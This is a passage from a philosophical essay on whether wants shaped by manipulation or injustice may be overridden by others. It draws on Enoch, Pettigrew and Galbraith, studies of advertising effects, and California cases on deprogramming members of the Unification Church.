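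Holt's case is different. Holt has never wanted children, but their society punishes childless people in many ways, and their partner adds to the pressure. Holt still doesn't want a child, but agrees to have one to escape the pressure. Raising the child then changes how Holt sees the work. Imaginative play, which had seemed dull and repetitive, becomes a way to bond, and correcting the child, which had seemed authoritarian, becomes part of helping them find out who they are. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew says, that consent is fully effective, even though unjust pressure led to the want behind it.

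He thinks the difference is attention, and compares Holt with a woman in an example by the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. The woman at first finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified, but after thinking about her carefully comes to see her as refreshingly simple and spontaneous. Holt's preferences likewise changed because Holt attended to the thing itself. The generous host wanted to be generous because it was safer than pretending and risking a slip. The patient adopted a belief about what makes a life valuable and turned it into a preference about her own life.

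The underlying test is how much room an influence leaves a person to decide what to want, and what resources it leaves them for doing so. The threat of severe punishment left the host little room. The patient may have had room, but she lacked the resources to use it, such as access to other ways of thinking. Being forced to spend time with a child left Holt more of both. None of these influences removes a person's agency completely, as involuntary hypnosis would.

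The test explains the cases that were difficult for Enoch. The kidnapper confined the pianist but left him to make up his own mind about music, and he came to love it by playing it. The activist had to work with other people but was free to go on disliking it. The test also explains why the injustice can be serious without spoiling the want. Holt's partner behaved badly, but it would still be absurd to tell Holt that they don't really want another baby.

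The amount of room each had doesn't by itself distinguish Holt from the host. Both faced punishment for behaving as though they had the wrong preferences, and it isn't obvious that the host's family left less room than a society that punishes the childless in many ways. But the host came to want what other people demanded as a protection against them, while Holt held out and changed later for another reason. It may be hard to tell which of these has happened. A tired parent who can't undo the decision has a strong motive to see dull games as precious, much as the fox has a motive to think the grapes sour. Holt could describe the change in the same words whether it came from attention or from making the best of things, and a judge would have little other evidence.

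The test at least shows what to look for in Mrs Lowe's case. Nobody punishes old people in her district for wanting to stay at home, so she has room to decide. But she may lack resources, since she knows nobody who lives with carers. Pettigrew's theory applies to her only if she formed her want under unjust pressure. He finds it natural to think that the pressure must be unjust, but leaves others to explain why. The islander who gathers seaweed has as few other ways of thinking as the patient, but he got that way without anybody treating him unjustly.

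## Whether most wants count as manipulated

Everybody is in something like the islander's position. Nobody chooses the family, country or decade they grow up in, and few people could explain how these led them to want a garden, a degree or a third child. If such influences are enough to make a want manipulated, hardly any want escapes. The objection to broad definitions of manipulation runs as follows:

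1. Influences that people did not choose and barely understand have shaped nearly all their wants.
2. A criterion that such influences satisfy therefore counts nearly all wants as manipulated.
3. Others may override a want if it is manipulated.
4. So, on that criterion, others may override nearly anything that anyone wants.
5. They may not do so, and therefore the criterion is wrong.

Pettigrew raises a version of this problem for adaptive preferences. Even the most privileged people have limited options, and they often come to value what they can have more than they otherwise would. If every such preference had an autonomy deficit, and a deficit removed the usual presumption against interference, there would be very little presumption against interfering with anything anyone does. Pettigrew says this "sounds awful", and he thinks it is why Enoch looks for something that separates the troubling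 adaptive preferences from the rest.

Outside influences very likely shape nearly all wants. Enoch himself presumes that none of our preferences is entirely self-created, but that some are autonomous. So the objection depends on which influences a criterion counts as manipulation, and on what others may do once they find that a want is manipulated.

### Silk shirts and poetry

Economists had a similar dispute more than sixty years earlier. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that a rich country must keep producing more because people keep wanting more. He held that a person's wants are urgent only if they are "original with himself". His example was a man whom demons attack every morning, giving him a passion for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Finding him the shirts would make sense. But if he had bred the demons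 himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might do better with fewer demons. Galbraith thought consumers in rich countries were like the man who bred his own demons, because one person's purchases make the neighbours want the same things, and the firms that make the goods also make people want them through advertising.

Galbraith objected to wants that come from the same process that satisfies them. He allowed that wants might have frivolous or even immoral origins and still be worth satisfying. He also argued that a want cannot be very urgent if advertising can create it, since a hungry man needs nobody to tell him he is hungry.

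The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that this reasoning would make most of civilisation unimportant. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any. Schools try to give pupils a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. If a pupil loves poetry only because his teachers taught him to, Galbraith's principle implies that satisfying this love is unimportant.

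Hayek is right about the principle. A boy who had never come across a poem would not miss poetry, so his lessons created the want that the library satisfies, but few people would conclude that he gained nothing. If a silk shirt is worth less to its owner than the poems are to the boy, that is probably because the shirt does less for its owner, not because of how he came to want it.

Galbraith's conclusion was narrower than Hayek's reply suggests, though. It was that we can't assume people are better off when their society produces more, since the extra goods may only satisfy extra wants. Hayek took him to be justifying coercion, to make people spend their income on purposes Galbraith approved of. But a government can discount a want without overriding it. For example, it can give the demand for shirts less weight when it decides what to tax, and still let anyone who wants a shirt buy one.

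Hayek also denied that producers determine what people want. Each producer tries to, but its advertising competes with that of its rivals and with the example of other consumers, and buyers still choose among all the offers. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what consumers would want, so it matters how much advertising can shape wants.

### What advertising does to sales

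*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) matched 288 of the 500 best-selling brands in a large set of American retail data to records of television advertising. It used weekly sales in 12,671 stores from 2010 to 2014. Such data are hard to interpret because firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell most, so sales and advertising would rise together even if the adverts did nothing.

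To deal with this, Shapiro and colleagues controlled for each store's usual sales, the season, and national changes from month to month. Much of the remaining variation in advertising arises because firms buy most of their airtime in bulk, well in advance, and later take whatever slots are available or cheap. A town may therefore get more adverts one week for reasons unrelated to what its residents want. As a check, the three economists compared counties on either side of the boundary between two television markets and found nearly identical results.

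They measured advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales eventually change when advertising rises by 1%. In their main model, a week's advertising keeps 90% of its force a week later, 81% after two weeks, and so on for a year. The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean was 0.023. A firm with the median elasticity that permanently doubled its advertising would sell about 1% more, because 2 to the power of 0.014 is about 1.01. Reviews of earlier published studies had reported averages above 0.15. At an elasticity of 0.15, doubling advertising would raise sales by about 11%. For two thirds of the brands, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. By the same estimates, a typical brand would gain more from cutting its price by 1% than from doubling its advertising. For more than 80% of the brands, advertising in an average week cost more than it earned.

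This is good evidence for Hayek's claim that no producer can determine what people want, but much weaker evidence about whether advertising as a whole creates wants. The economists had to control for each store's usual sales, so if decades of cola adverts had given a town a taste for cola, their results would not show it. The brands were also mostly well established, and Shapiro and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to new products, which Galbraith thought firms could not launch without a campaign.

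A brand's sales may also fail to reflect how its advertising affects other products or the way people choose. *The effects of banning advertising in junk food markets*, a study of crisps, found that advertising expanded the whole market and made shoppers less sensitive to price and less willing to pay for healthier crisps. The two effects on shoppers are changes in how much weight people give to their reasons, which Ware counted among the things a manipulator can change.

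Larger effects appear when a whole medium is new. *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?* uses the introduction of television in the United States to estimate its effect on smoking. In the preferred estimates, television raised the share of smokers in the population by 5 to 15 percentage points and produced roughly 11 million additional smokers between 1946 and 1970. People aged 16 to 21 were especially susceptible. Some of the increase may be due to programmes in which people smoked, so the estimates don't measure the effect of advertising alone.

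None of these figures shows whether anyone was manipulated. A large effect on sales might come from useful information, and a small average effect might hide a strong effect on a few suggestible people. Michael Phillips surveyed the evidence in 1997 and concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power. Even if he is right, that does not answer the objection that most wants would count as manipulated, because a man who got his taste for silk from his father or friends, rather than from adverts, still did not invent it himself.

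### Six wants

To compare the criteria, we need to settle some details of the examples. The acid drinker thinks his glass contains punch, and the acid got there by accident. The self-starving woman knows what hunger is doing to her. The Gary resident is a steelworker in the 1950s who dislikes the smoke but wants the city to leave the mill alone, because he expects, correctly, that he would lose his job if the city imposed controls. The silk-shirt buyer has seen months of adverts showing elegant men in silk. He knows what the shirts cost and thinks he simply likes the feel of them. The musical teenager now prefers philosophy to composing, and nobody misled her about her talent. The pupil loves poetry because a gifted teacher set out to make him love it.

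| A want is manipulated if... | Acid drinker | Self-starving woman | Gary resident | Silk-shirt buyer | Musical teenager | Poetry pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a responsible manipulator produced it | No | Disputed | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| the person does not know what he is choosing | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| it depends on its origin staying hidden | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
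| it rests on damaged reasoning | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| biased institutions helped to produce it | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| injustice towards the person shaped it | No | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |

If the acid drinker learned how he came to want the glass, he would stop wanting it, but mainly because he would learn a fact he had missed. The same is true of Mrs Hall and the letters. He draws a sensible conclusion from what he believes, so his reasoning is damaged only if one false belief is enough to damage it.

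The self-starving woman's mother steered her towards eating last, much as the cricket-loving father steered his son, so Ware's conditions may be met. They are not met if the daughter understood what her mother was doing, or if people would not hold one mother responsible for a custom that everyone around her followed. The daughter's want depends on a hidden origin only if, like the fox, she is consoling herself without realising it. Her reasoning is sound by her own standards but not by most outsiders' standards.

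The steelworker's case is disputed because a single powerful company limited his options, and it is unclear whether the company also changed what he wanted. Enoch would say that the steelworker is choosing the best of a bad set of options, and that others have no less reason to leave him alone. If he had stopped minding the smoke, there would be a stronger case that bias or injustice had shaped his want. People could also disagree about whether the company wronged the residents by polluting their air.

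The firm that sells silk shirts wanted the man to buy one and is responsible for its campaign. But he knows that adverts exist to sell things, and Ware does not settle how much more he would have to understand to no longer count as manipulated. The want passes Colburn's test if the man would still want the shirt, for the same reasons, after someone explained the adverts to him. His reasoning is damaged if he half believes that silk will make him elegant, but perhaps not if he just enjoys dressing like the men in the adverts.

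Enoch thinks a preference like the teenager's is usually irrational in some way. A good reason to prefer philosophy would be a fact about philosophy, such as that it is more interesting than she had thought. Her reason is that it would be painful to go on preferring music, which is a fact about having the preference. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because somebody will pay you to. But he also thinks adapting is often a very good idea, and that this sort of irrationality does not make a preference any less one's own. Whether her want has a hidden origin depends on whether she could notice why she changed her mind and still prefer philosophy.

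The pupil is the most important case for the objection, because most ordinary wants resemble his. Ware's conditions seem to cover him as they covered the boy whose father loved cricket, so Ware again needs a separate account of education to exclude him. The criterion of biased institutions also covers him, since a timetable with five hours of English and no woodwork favours some tastes over others. A criterion based only on whether people know where their wants came from would cover him too, because by the age of forty he may have forgotten the teacher.

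The objection is therefore strong against criteria based on bias or simple unawareness, and has some force against Ware's criterion. It has little force against a criterion of ignorance, if that means ignorance of the thing the person is choosing. If not knowing about a better alternative were enough, the criterion would cover many everyday purchases, as Taylor's example of the branded medicine showed.

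### Narrower criteria

A definition of manipulation could avoid covering most wants by requiring that someone be responsible for the manipulation. This would exclude wants that come from the climate, a person's native language or the limits of their talent. But parents, teachers and advertisers produce many of our wants on purpose, so many wants would still meet this requirement.

It is also doubtful that requiring deliberate influence excludes the right wants. Deliberate influence can wrong someone even when the same influence would be innocent as an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this in reply to some defenders of nudges, who argue that deliberate influence is acceptable because accidental influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria, for example, has to put something at eye level. Passengers on a crowded underground train cannot avoid bumping into each other either,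 but this does not entitle one of them to bump a rival candidate out of the door to make him late for a job interview. However, the rival would be just as late if the crowd had pushed him out, and a want may likewise be just as defective when nobody intended to produce it.

Requiring injustice excludes the cases of the pupil, the teenager and probably the shirt buyer. How much else it excludes depends on what counts as unjust. If any society with unequal schools wrongs the children who go to the worse ones, then the wants of millions of people have a deficit, because those schools helped to shape their ambitions, tastes and friendships. Enoch raises this difficulty himself, saying that very few of our preferences are autonomous given a fairly expansive theory of injustice.

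He replies that most of these preferences would be less than fully autonomous, which is "a sad thought, perhaps, but not an implausible one". If injustice has affected nearly everything people want, he argues, that is a problem with politics, or perhaps with the human condition, and his theory's ability to diagnose it is an advantage. This is a reasonable defence of the theory as a diagnosis, since a test isn't necessarily faulty because it finds a problem in almost every case.

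The diagnosis is less satisfactory if it is also used to decide whose wants others must respect, because the person with the deficit is the one who suffered the injustice. A landlord's son and a tenant's son might both want to leave school at sixteen, though only the tenant's son went to a school so bad that it wronged him. If a deficit weakens the protection a person's wants receive, an official has less reason to leave the tenant's son alone than to leave the landlord's son alone. The official may mean to help, but the tenant's son would have less say over his own life because others had already treated him unjustly.

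Narrowing the criterion also has a drawback. In the table, Enoch's criterion misses the acid drinker, just as Ware's does. A liberal could add ignorance as another way for a want to be manipulated, but each addition makes the criterion broader. If meeting any one of the six conditions made a want manipulated, at least four of the six examples would count, and perhaps all of them.

### Small deficits and large ones

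Treating manipulation as a matter of degree is a more promising reply. Suppose the reason to leave a fully autonomous want alone has a strength of 100, and a deficit of *d*, between 0 and 1, reduces this to 100 × (1 − *d*). If a slightly unfair timetable gives the pupil's love of poetry a deficit of 0.05, the reason to leave him alone still has a strength of 95. If the self-starving woman's deficit is 0.8, the reason to leave her alone has a strength of 20. An official whose reason for helping either of them has a strength of 30 might then have a case for interfering with her but not with him. Nobody can measure these quantities, but the example shows how nearly every want could have a deficit while very few lost much protection.

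This works only if most deficits are small, and Enoch admits that many of our preferences may be "far less" than fully autonomous. If a typical deficit were 0.8, most people would have as little protection as the self-starving woman. The size of the deficit also depends on which influences count. The television study suggests that a single brand's adverts usually make little difference to what people buy, so a deficit due to those adverts alone would usually be small. But if we counted every influence that a person did not choose, including parents, friends, schools and adverts, he might have contributed nothing himself. A criterion that counts all outside influence as manipulation therefore fails even if manipulation comes in degrees.

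One can also accept that most wants are manipulated and ask what follows. Enoch partly does this. He describes a low-paid employee at the American retailer Walmart who believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, though nobody in his family has been to college and probably nobody ever will. The employee votes on the basis of this belief, which an unjust society has paid to spread. Enoch says the employee's political choices lack the value of autonomous choices. Many voters hold some false belief that somebody paid to spread, so a great many votes may also lack that value.

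But it would be alarming to conclude that officials could ignore those votes. Besides the question of interference, Pettigrew raises the question of whether adaptive preferences should count at all when a group decides what to do, and he leaves it open. If such preferences did not count, a government that had misled its citizens could use their false beliefs as a reason not to listen to them.

### What the objection assumes

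The alarming conclusion requires both a broad criterion and step 3 of the argument, the sufficiency premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar combination in the ethics of influence. If manipulation is every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and manipulation is always wrong, then no influence except rational persuasion is ever legitimate. Few people could accept that, but one can keep the definition and avoid this result by denying that manipulation is always wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks biased institutions have manipulated nearly everybody's wants can deny that this permits anyone to override those wants.

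Pettigrew's version of the objection assumes only that manipulated wants lose the presumption against interference, and Enoch accepts something close to this. He insists that an autonomy deficit is not itself a reason to interfere, but he also says that the more injustice shaped a want, the weaker the usual autonomy-based reason to leave it alone, and that this reason may disappear. An official would then still need some reason to act, but a trivial one might be enough. If the adverts had removed this protection from the shirt buyer's want, an official might be justified in stopping the sale just because the buyer would be slightly happier with the money in a savings account.

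So a broad criterion is acceptable only if manipulated wants keep most of their protection, either because their deficits are small or because something besides their history protects them. One of Pettigrew's examples suggests that something else does protect them. A lesbian woman in Britain in 2012 comes to prefer staying unmarried because the law does not allow her to marry the woman she loves. An unjust law shaped this preference, so it has a deficit on Enoch's criterion, perhaps a large one. Suppose she still has this preference in 2014, when the law changes, and her sister correctly believes that she would be a little happier married. The sister may tell her so, but hardly anyone would think the sister may arrange the wedding against the woman's wishes.

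## Whether a manipulated want may be overridden

The woman who prefers to stay unmarried is still protected from her sister's plans, even though an unjust law shaped her preference. Enoch's theory can explain why, because his argument about interference concerns only one of the two values he finds in autonomy.

The argument starts with consent. When a man lets his neighbour take his bicycle, his consent permits what would otherwise be theft. Enoch thinks people have this power because they could not live autonomous lives without it. Someone whose agreement made no difference to what others may do to her body or belongings would not direct those parts of her life. The usual reason not to interfere with people's choices also comes from autonomy, and it covers foolish choices as well as wise ones.

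But Enoch doesn't think going without food yet again makes the self-starving woman more the author of her life, so non-alienation gives little or no reason to leave her choice alone. He calls this conclusion dangerous but accepts it.

Enoch supports his conclusion with a comparison. Suppose a friend wants your help to open a restaurant in a village of two hundred people. You have some reason to help even if you think the plan is a mistake, because it is his life. Enoch thinks you have less reason if he wants the restaurant only because of injustices he has suffered. That is plausible, but refusing to help is much less serious than stopping him. Many reasons for declining to lend him £5,000 would not entitle you to tear up his lease. Enoch concedes that the comparison supports his conclusion without proving it.

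None of this affects sovereignty. Let *S* be the strength of the reason to leave a want alone that comes from sovereignty, and *N* the strength of the reason that comes from non-alienation. A deficit *d* reduces only *N*, so the total is *S* + *N*(1 − *d*). If *S* is 60 and *N* is 40, a deficit of 0.8 lowers the total from 100 to 68, compared with 20 when the deficit applied to both reasons. At 68, the sister cannot arrange a wedding for the sake of a little extra happiness. Enoch doesn't assign weights like these, and in 2020 he left the question of when sovereignty prevails to a later article. He suggested only that somewhat less might be enough to outweigh sovereignty once non-alienation no longer counts. The protection a manipulated want keeps therefore depends mainly on *S*, and his argument provides no way to estimate it.

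Enoch also lists reasons not to intervene that do not depend on autonomy. Interventions are expensive and usually succeed only in part. It is hard to tell how much injustice contributed to a want, or whether a woman's values were shaped by injustice or she is making the best of bad options. It may be wiser to protect choices in general, even though some don't merit protection. People who disagree deeply about what is unjust also have to live together, which may require compromise.

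### Mill and the Mormon wives

Enoch accuses Mill of treating consent as settling the matter. In *On Liberty*, Mill condemned the polygamy that Mormons then practised in Utah, but opposed suppressing it by force, partly because it was "voluntary on the part of the women concerned in it". Enoch objects that Mill saw no need to ask how the women had come to agree, though Enoch does not say that Mill's conclusion was wrong.

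This is a little unfair. In the same sentence, Mill explains that custom teaches women to think of marriage as the one thing they need, so many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. He saw that custom shaped the want, but he says that Mormon wives' choice is as voluntary as in any other form of marriage. If custom had spoiled their consent, it had presumably spoiled the consent of many wives in London too, and nobody proposed to break up those marriages. Mill's tolerance also depended on the Mormons letting dissatisfied members leave, and he thought outsiders had no business intervening unless the women asked for help.

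But Mill does not say exactly what the women had consented to. Enoch points out that people often consent to one thing rather than another. Suppose a woman would most like to be a man's only wife, or to live alone without disgrace, and her community allows neither. She may consent to being a third wife rather than a spinster without consenting to having only those two options, and her consent to the marriage does not excuse whoever took the others away.

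If a woman would choose to be a third wife whatever the alternatives, because an unjust upbringing taught her to, non-alienation gives no reason to respect her consent. Enoch still thinks that ignoring her decision would violate her sovereignty, and that there may be good practical reasons not to prosecute her husband. The state may have failed her earlier by not ensuring she had decent options. That is a reason to provide schools, jobs and housing for women who leave. Without these, women can make little use of Mill's right to leave.

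### Doubting people who have already been wronged

Discounting the wants of oppressed people may wrong them a second time. Many disabled people say they are as happy as anyone else, refuse cures and march in Disability Pride parades. Non-disabled people often find this surprising, and one way to explain it away is to say that disabled people have adapted to a misfortune and that others therefore need not take their word for it. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon warns that mistrusting people in this way without justification, when they already suffer injustice, may itself be a serious injustice. She cites Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that misapplying the idea of adaptive preferences can entrench people's existing biases. Other critics have complained that Western feminists treat women in poorer countries as "dupes of patriarchy".

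The warning is strongest when the only evidence against a want is that the observer would not share it. But Begon also thinks that if we believed everyone who claims to be content, we would miss a great deal of mistreatment that nobody complains about. She suggests asking what we are using a preference to find out. A person can be a reliable guide to her own well-being but not to what others owe her, or the other way round. A wheelchair user may be right that her life is going well, but if she has also come to think that she has no claim to a ramp at the town hall, the council should not rely on that belief.

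The council can build the ramp without contradicting anything she says about her own life, and she can still use the side door if she likes it. But anyone who overrides her wants has to doubt her about her own good, the subject she probably knows most about. Begon does think that some adaptive preferences undermine a person's authority about her own well-being, namely those she holds for reasons that are necessarily hidden from her. But Begon adds that nearly everyone has some of these. That makes the diagnosis less insulting, but also a poor reason for singling anyone out.

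### Five converts and their parents

In March 1977, the parents of five adult members of the Unification Church, which followed the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, asked a San Francisco court for custody of their children. The children were four women and a man aged 21 to 26, according to Christianity Today's *Deprogramming Cults Fight Back*. The parents wanted them "deprogrammed", which meant confining and arguing with them until they gave up the church. They relied on a California statute that let a court appoint a conservator, someone with legal control over another adult, for a person likely to be "deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons".

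The parents' lawyers said the church had worn down the converts' judgement with isolation, fear, guilt, and too little food and sleep. The parents' psychiatrist, who had spent about an hour and a quarter with each convert, described them as wide-eyed and vague, with childlike smiles and little idea of current events. He agreed that one of them, Barbara Underwood, had no symptoms of any standard mental disorder. Experts for the other side disputed his findings, and all five converts testified that they wanted to continue as they were.

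The judge, S. Lee Vavuris, gave the parents custody for thirty days without making any findings about what the church had done to anyone. He said he could see a parent's love for his child and did not even have to go beyond that. Love is a reason to trust the parents' motives, but it is not evidence about a grown woman's reasoning, and it would have supported custody equally well if she had become a Carmelite nun.

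In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), the California Court of Appeal set aside the orders against the two converts who were still contesting them, holding that the statute was too vague. The money someone loses to a swindler can be measured, but the judges knew of no such measure for beliefs. They also thought that in an age of television and psychological salesmanship, everybody meets artful and designing persons "at every turn". This is the overbreadth objection again, used here to protect people from a judge's orders.

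The court also held that, under any reading of the statute, an adult could not lose her liberty unless she was gravely disabled, meaning unable to provide her own food, clothing or shelter, and nobody had shown that the converts were. Finally, it held that the orders violated their religious freedom, because a court that asks whether faith or coercion changed someone's life is in effect questioning her faith. The court said that letting parents bypass the safeguards of mental health law would be "to license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

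The California Court of Appeal accepted that some of the testimony, if believed, showed that the church had brainwashed the converts. It still would not let the parents override what the converts wanted, so it rejected the sufficiency premise, at least where liberty is at stake. Under amendments that took effect in July 1977, a substantial inability to resist "fraud or undue influence" could justify putting someone else in charge of a person's property, but not of the person herself. English law gave Hayden more scope to override Mr Meyers's wishes. A Californian judge would have had to ask whether Mr Meyers could keep himself fed and sheltered and, given how the social workers found him, might still have ruled against him.

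Ware may have had this case in mind. A note in *The Concept of Manipulation* cites a report in the *International Herald Tribune* of 26–27 March 1977 but does not identify the case. The dates fit, since Vavuris announced his decision on 24 March and signed the orders the next day, but there is no other evidence.

### Undoing, correcting and taking over

Courts have less difficulty with manipulation when the manipulated person is the one asking for help. In English and American law, someone who made a contract under another person's undue influence can usually have it set aside. If he is content with the bargain once he is free of the influence, he can keep it instead.

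A later case against the same church shows how such a remedy works. In January 1979, two men at a San Francisco bus stop invited David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate who was unsure what to do next, to dinner. They told him their group had no religious connection. He went on to a farm and then a camp, where he spent his days in lectures, exercise and discussion, and members accompanied him everywhere. On the twelfth day, one of them admitted they belonged to the Unification Church. Molko was angry but agreed to stay, and later gave the church $6,000 and joined it. As he left the California bar examination, deprogrammers hired by his parents abducted him and took him to a motel, and three days later he left the church.

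In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), the California Supreme Court allowed Molko to sue the Unification Church for fraud and for the return of his gift, which he said the church had obtained by undue influence. The church replied that he had known the truth before he joined, so its lies could not be why he joined. Molko answered that by then the church had made him incapable of refusing, and the court left that question for a trial. If he was right, telling someone what is influencing him may not be enough to free him from it. The decision was 6 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*, and the majority distinguished religious belief, which has full protection, from religious conduct, which the state may restrict.

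If Molko had won at trial, he would have gotten his money back, and every current member could have carried on as before. He could even have rejoined the church himself. But he asked for the money only after his parents' deprogrammers had worked on him, so his wish to sue may have been no more his own than his wish to give. By 1988 he had had years to reconsider, which is some reassurance that the wish to sue was his own. The California Supreme Court also let the church continue its case against Neil Maxwell, whom the church accused of kidnapping and deprogramming Molko.

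Regulators can sometimes correct a manipulated want without knowing who has it. For decades, Warner-Lambert falsely advertised its mouthwash Listerine as a help against colds and sore throats. In 1975, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to correct the claim in its advertisements until it had spent about $10 million on them. A federal appeals court upheld most of the order in *Warner-Lambert v. FTC* (1977). It reasoned that people would keep buying Listerine for colds because of what they already believed, even if the company stopped making the claim. The correction let these customers reconsider, while those who used Listerine for their breath could ignore it.

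Molko's lawsuit and the Listerine order both left people free to go on wanting the same thing. Measures like these restore a person's ability to decide by removing a false belief or some pressure and then letting her choose either way. If somebody else settles the outcome, the measure replaces her decision. A good test is whether the person intervening would accept the original want if it survived. Delaying Mrs Hall's sale until she has read her letters passes this test, but Vavuris's order fails it if its purpose was to get the converts out of the church.

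The distinction matters because of sovereignty. As long as the letters stay hidden, Mrs Hall's nephew in effect decides what happens to her house. A judge who shows her the letters returns that decision to her. If he instead forbids the sale for good, he makes the decision in the nephew's place, which may well be an improvement but does not restore her sovereignty.

Restoring a decision can involve some compulsion. Hospital staff might ask a mother to leave the room before asking her daughter whether she wants a transfusion. Hayden could have kept KF away for three months and then asked Mr Meyers again. That would have come closer to restoring his decision, as long as Hayden was prepared to accept the same answer. But three months is a long time to a man of 97, and nobody could be sure it would be enough to undo the influence of a lifetime with his son.

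### What to put in place of the want

Sometimes there is no time to let a manipulated person decide again without the manipulation, or nobody can reach her. An official must then go by something other than the manipulated want, such as what she wanted before, what she would have wanted without the manipulation, or what is good for her.

Courts face this problem with wills, since they cannot ask the dead to choose again. They do not enforce a will made under undue influence. In *Hall v Hall* (1868), an English judge said that a testator may be "led but not driven". If a will fails, the property normally passes under the last valid one, which records an earlier want. If there isn't one, it passes under fixed rules, usually to close relatives, on the rough assumption that most people would want that. Either way, the judge does not ask who would make the best use of the money.

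There may be good evidence of an earlier want, as there is of Mrs Hall's, but earlier wants go out of date. Barbara Underwood's father told the court that she had once been curious, critical and interested in politics. She was 25 by then and had been in the church for four years. She would have changed in that time even if she had never heard of Moon, so restoring the wants she had at 21 would not have given her the life she would otherwise have had. The self-starving woman has no earlier want to restore.

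A better standard seems to be what the person would have wanted without the manipulation, but it is much easier to apply when undoing a decision than when making a new one. To cancel Molko's gift, a court needs to conclude only that he would not have made it without the undue influence. It doesn't have to work out what he would have done with the $6,000 instead. But a conservator who decides where a convert lives and whom she may see has to know what she would have wanted. If he doesn't know, he will probably rely on his own opinion.

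An official can always appeal to the person's interests, even when there is no earlier want and nobody can guess what she would otherwise have wanted. But a liberal official normally relies on people's wants to judge their interests, and here he has already decided not to rely on them. He can fairly safely assume that she has an interest in things people need whatever else they want, such as food and staying alive. Beyond those, he does best to choose the option that is easiest to reverse. A delayed sale can usually go ahead later, whereas Mrs Hall may never get her house back. Rather than force the self-starving woman to eat, a clinic could offer her meals that her sons cannot have, so that eating would take nothing from them. The man with the acid is an easy case because all three standards give the same answer.

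### Whether the overrider manipulates in turn

Blocking someone's choice need not change what they want, but it may still be similar to what the manipulator did. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons. Both insult people's dignity, fail to respect their autonomy, and replace their choices about their own lives with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less.

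Deprogrammers went further, because they tried to change the want itself. *Deprogramming The New Exorcism*, an article in *American Behavioral Scientist*, describes conservatorships that let parents hold adults until the presumed effects of a sect had worn off, which in practice meant until they recanted. By that standard, converts who listened carefully, thought it over and still believed were counted as still under the sect's influence.

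At the trial in San Francisco, the parents' psychiatrist said that coercive persuasion usually happens to people in captivity, who end up taking on the identity of those around them. The converts said that the church had not physically restrained them, and one had left for four days to think before coming back. The director of a deprogramming centre, who testified for the parents, acknowledged that deprogrammers told people they could not leave. On the point of captivity, then, the psychiatrist's description fitted deprogramming better than it fitted the conversions. In a footnote, the California Court of Appeal similarly compared stealing someone's beliefs by coercive persuasion with stealing them by "summary legal action".

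Whether deprogramming is manipulation depends on the account. It probably isn't on Ware's account, because the convert understands very well what is happening to him, and force is a better word for it. A convert who noticed the process and resisted it has not made the resulting want his own, on Christman's account. A deprogrammer who sincerely thought he was correcting a false belief would not be manipulating the convert, on Noggle's 1996 account. Neither would a sincere recruiter who used the same methods for the church, as long as he did not lie about who he was.

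What people want afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Three of the five converts recanted. Flaste (1977) reported in *What Attracts Young to Sects?* that when the court freed all five, two went straight back to the church. A former member had testified at the trial that counselling during his own conservatorship had helped him see how the church deceived people. He may have been right about the church, but converts also say they now see what they used to miss. The California Court of Appeal never resolved whether any of the five had freely asked to see deprogrammers, and it dropped the contempt charges against the parents partly to avoid disturbing families that had probably settled down.

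The safest way to avoid manipulating someone in turn is to use only methods that let her remain unconvinced. The women's groups in Andhra Pradesh probably changed what their members valued, but a member who disagreed could presumably leave. Open methods will sometimes fail where a trick would have succeeded. Anyone who uses a trick, even to save a life, should admit that he is manipulating someone for her own good rather than claim to be freeing her.

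### Doing without a definition

Neither Californian court needed a theory of manipulation to reach its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when and why manipulation is wrong, though it adds that an answer to the first will limit the possible answers to the second. Sophie Gibert and Anne Barnhill have each argued for an approach that makes a definition less important.

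Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, asks what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. She says that most philosophers look for a feature, such as hidden influence, that can be defined without moral terms and without mentioning any other wrong. Gibert instead appeals to people's rights against interference by others. These rights may or may not come from our capacity to act autonomously, but they are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. On a view like this, Mrs Hall's nephew wronged her by interfering with her post. We can be sure of that without first agreeing whether he manipulated her or whether she was still autonomous when she decided to sell.

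*Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. Gibert's examples of permissible manipulation come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, and the reply objects that people strongly disagree about whether such tactics are acceptable there. If manipulation is wrong by default, whether an act counts as manipulation still matters, because the manipulator has to justify it. But this doesn't settle whether a judge may override the victim's wants.

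Barnhill proposed her own definition of manipulation in 2014, but in a 2022 chapter she advises philosophers not to get bogged down in definitions. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, she suggests that when people call an online influence manipulative, we should find out what concerns them, then ask whether that form of influence is a problem and why.

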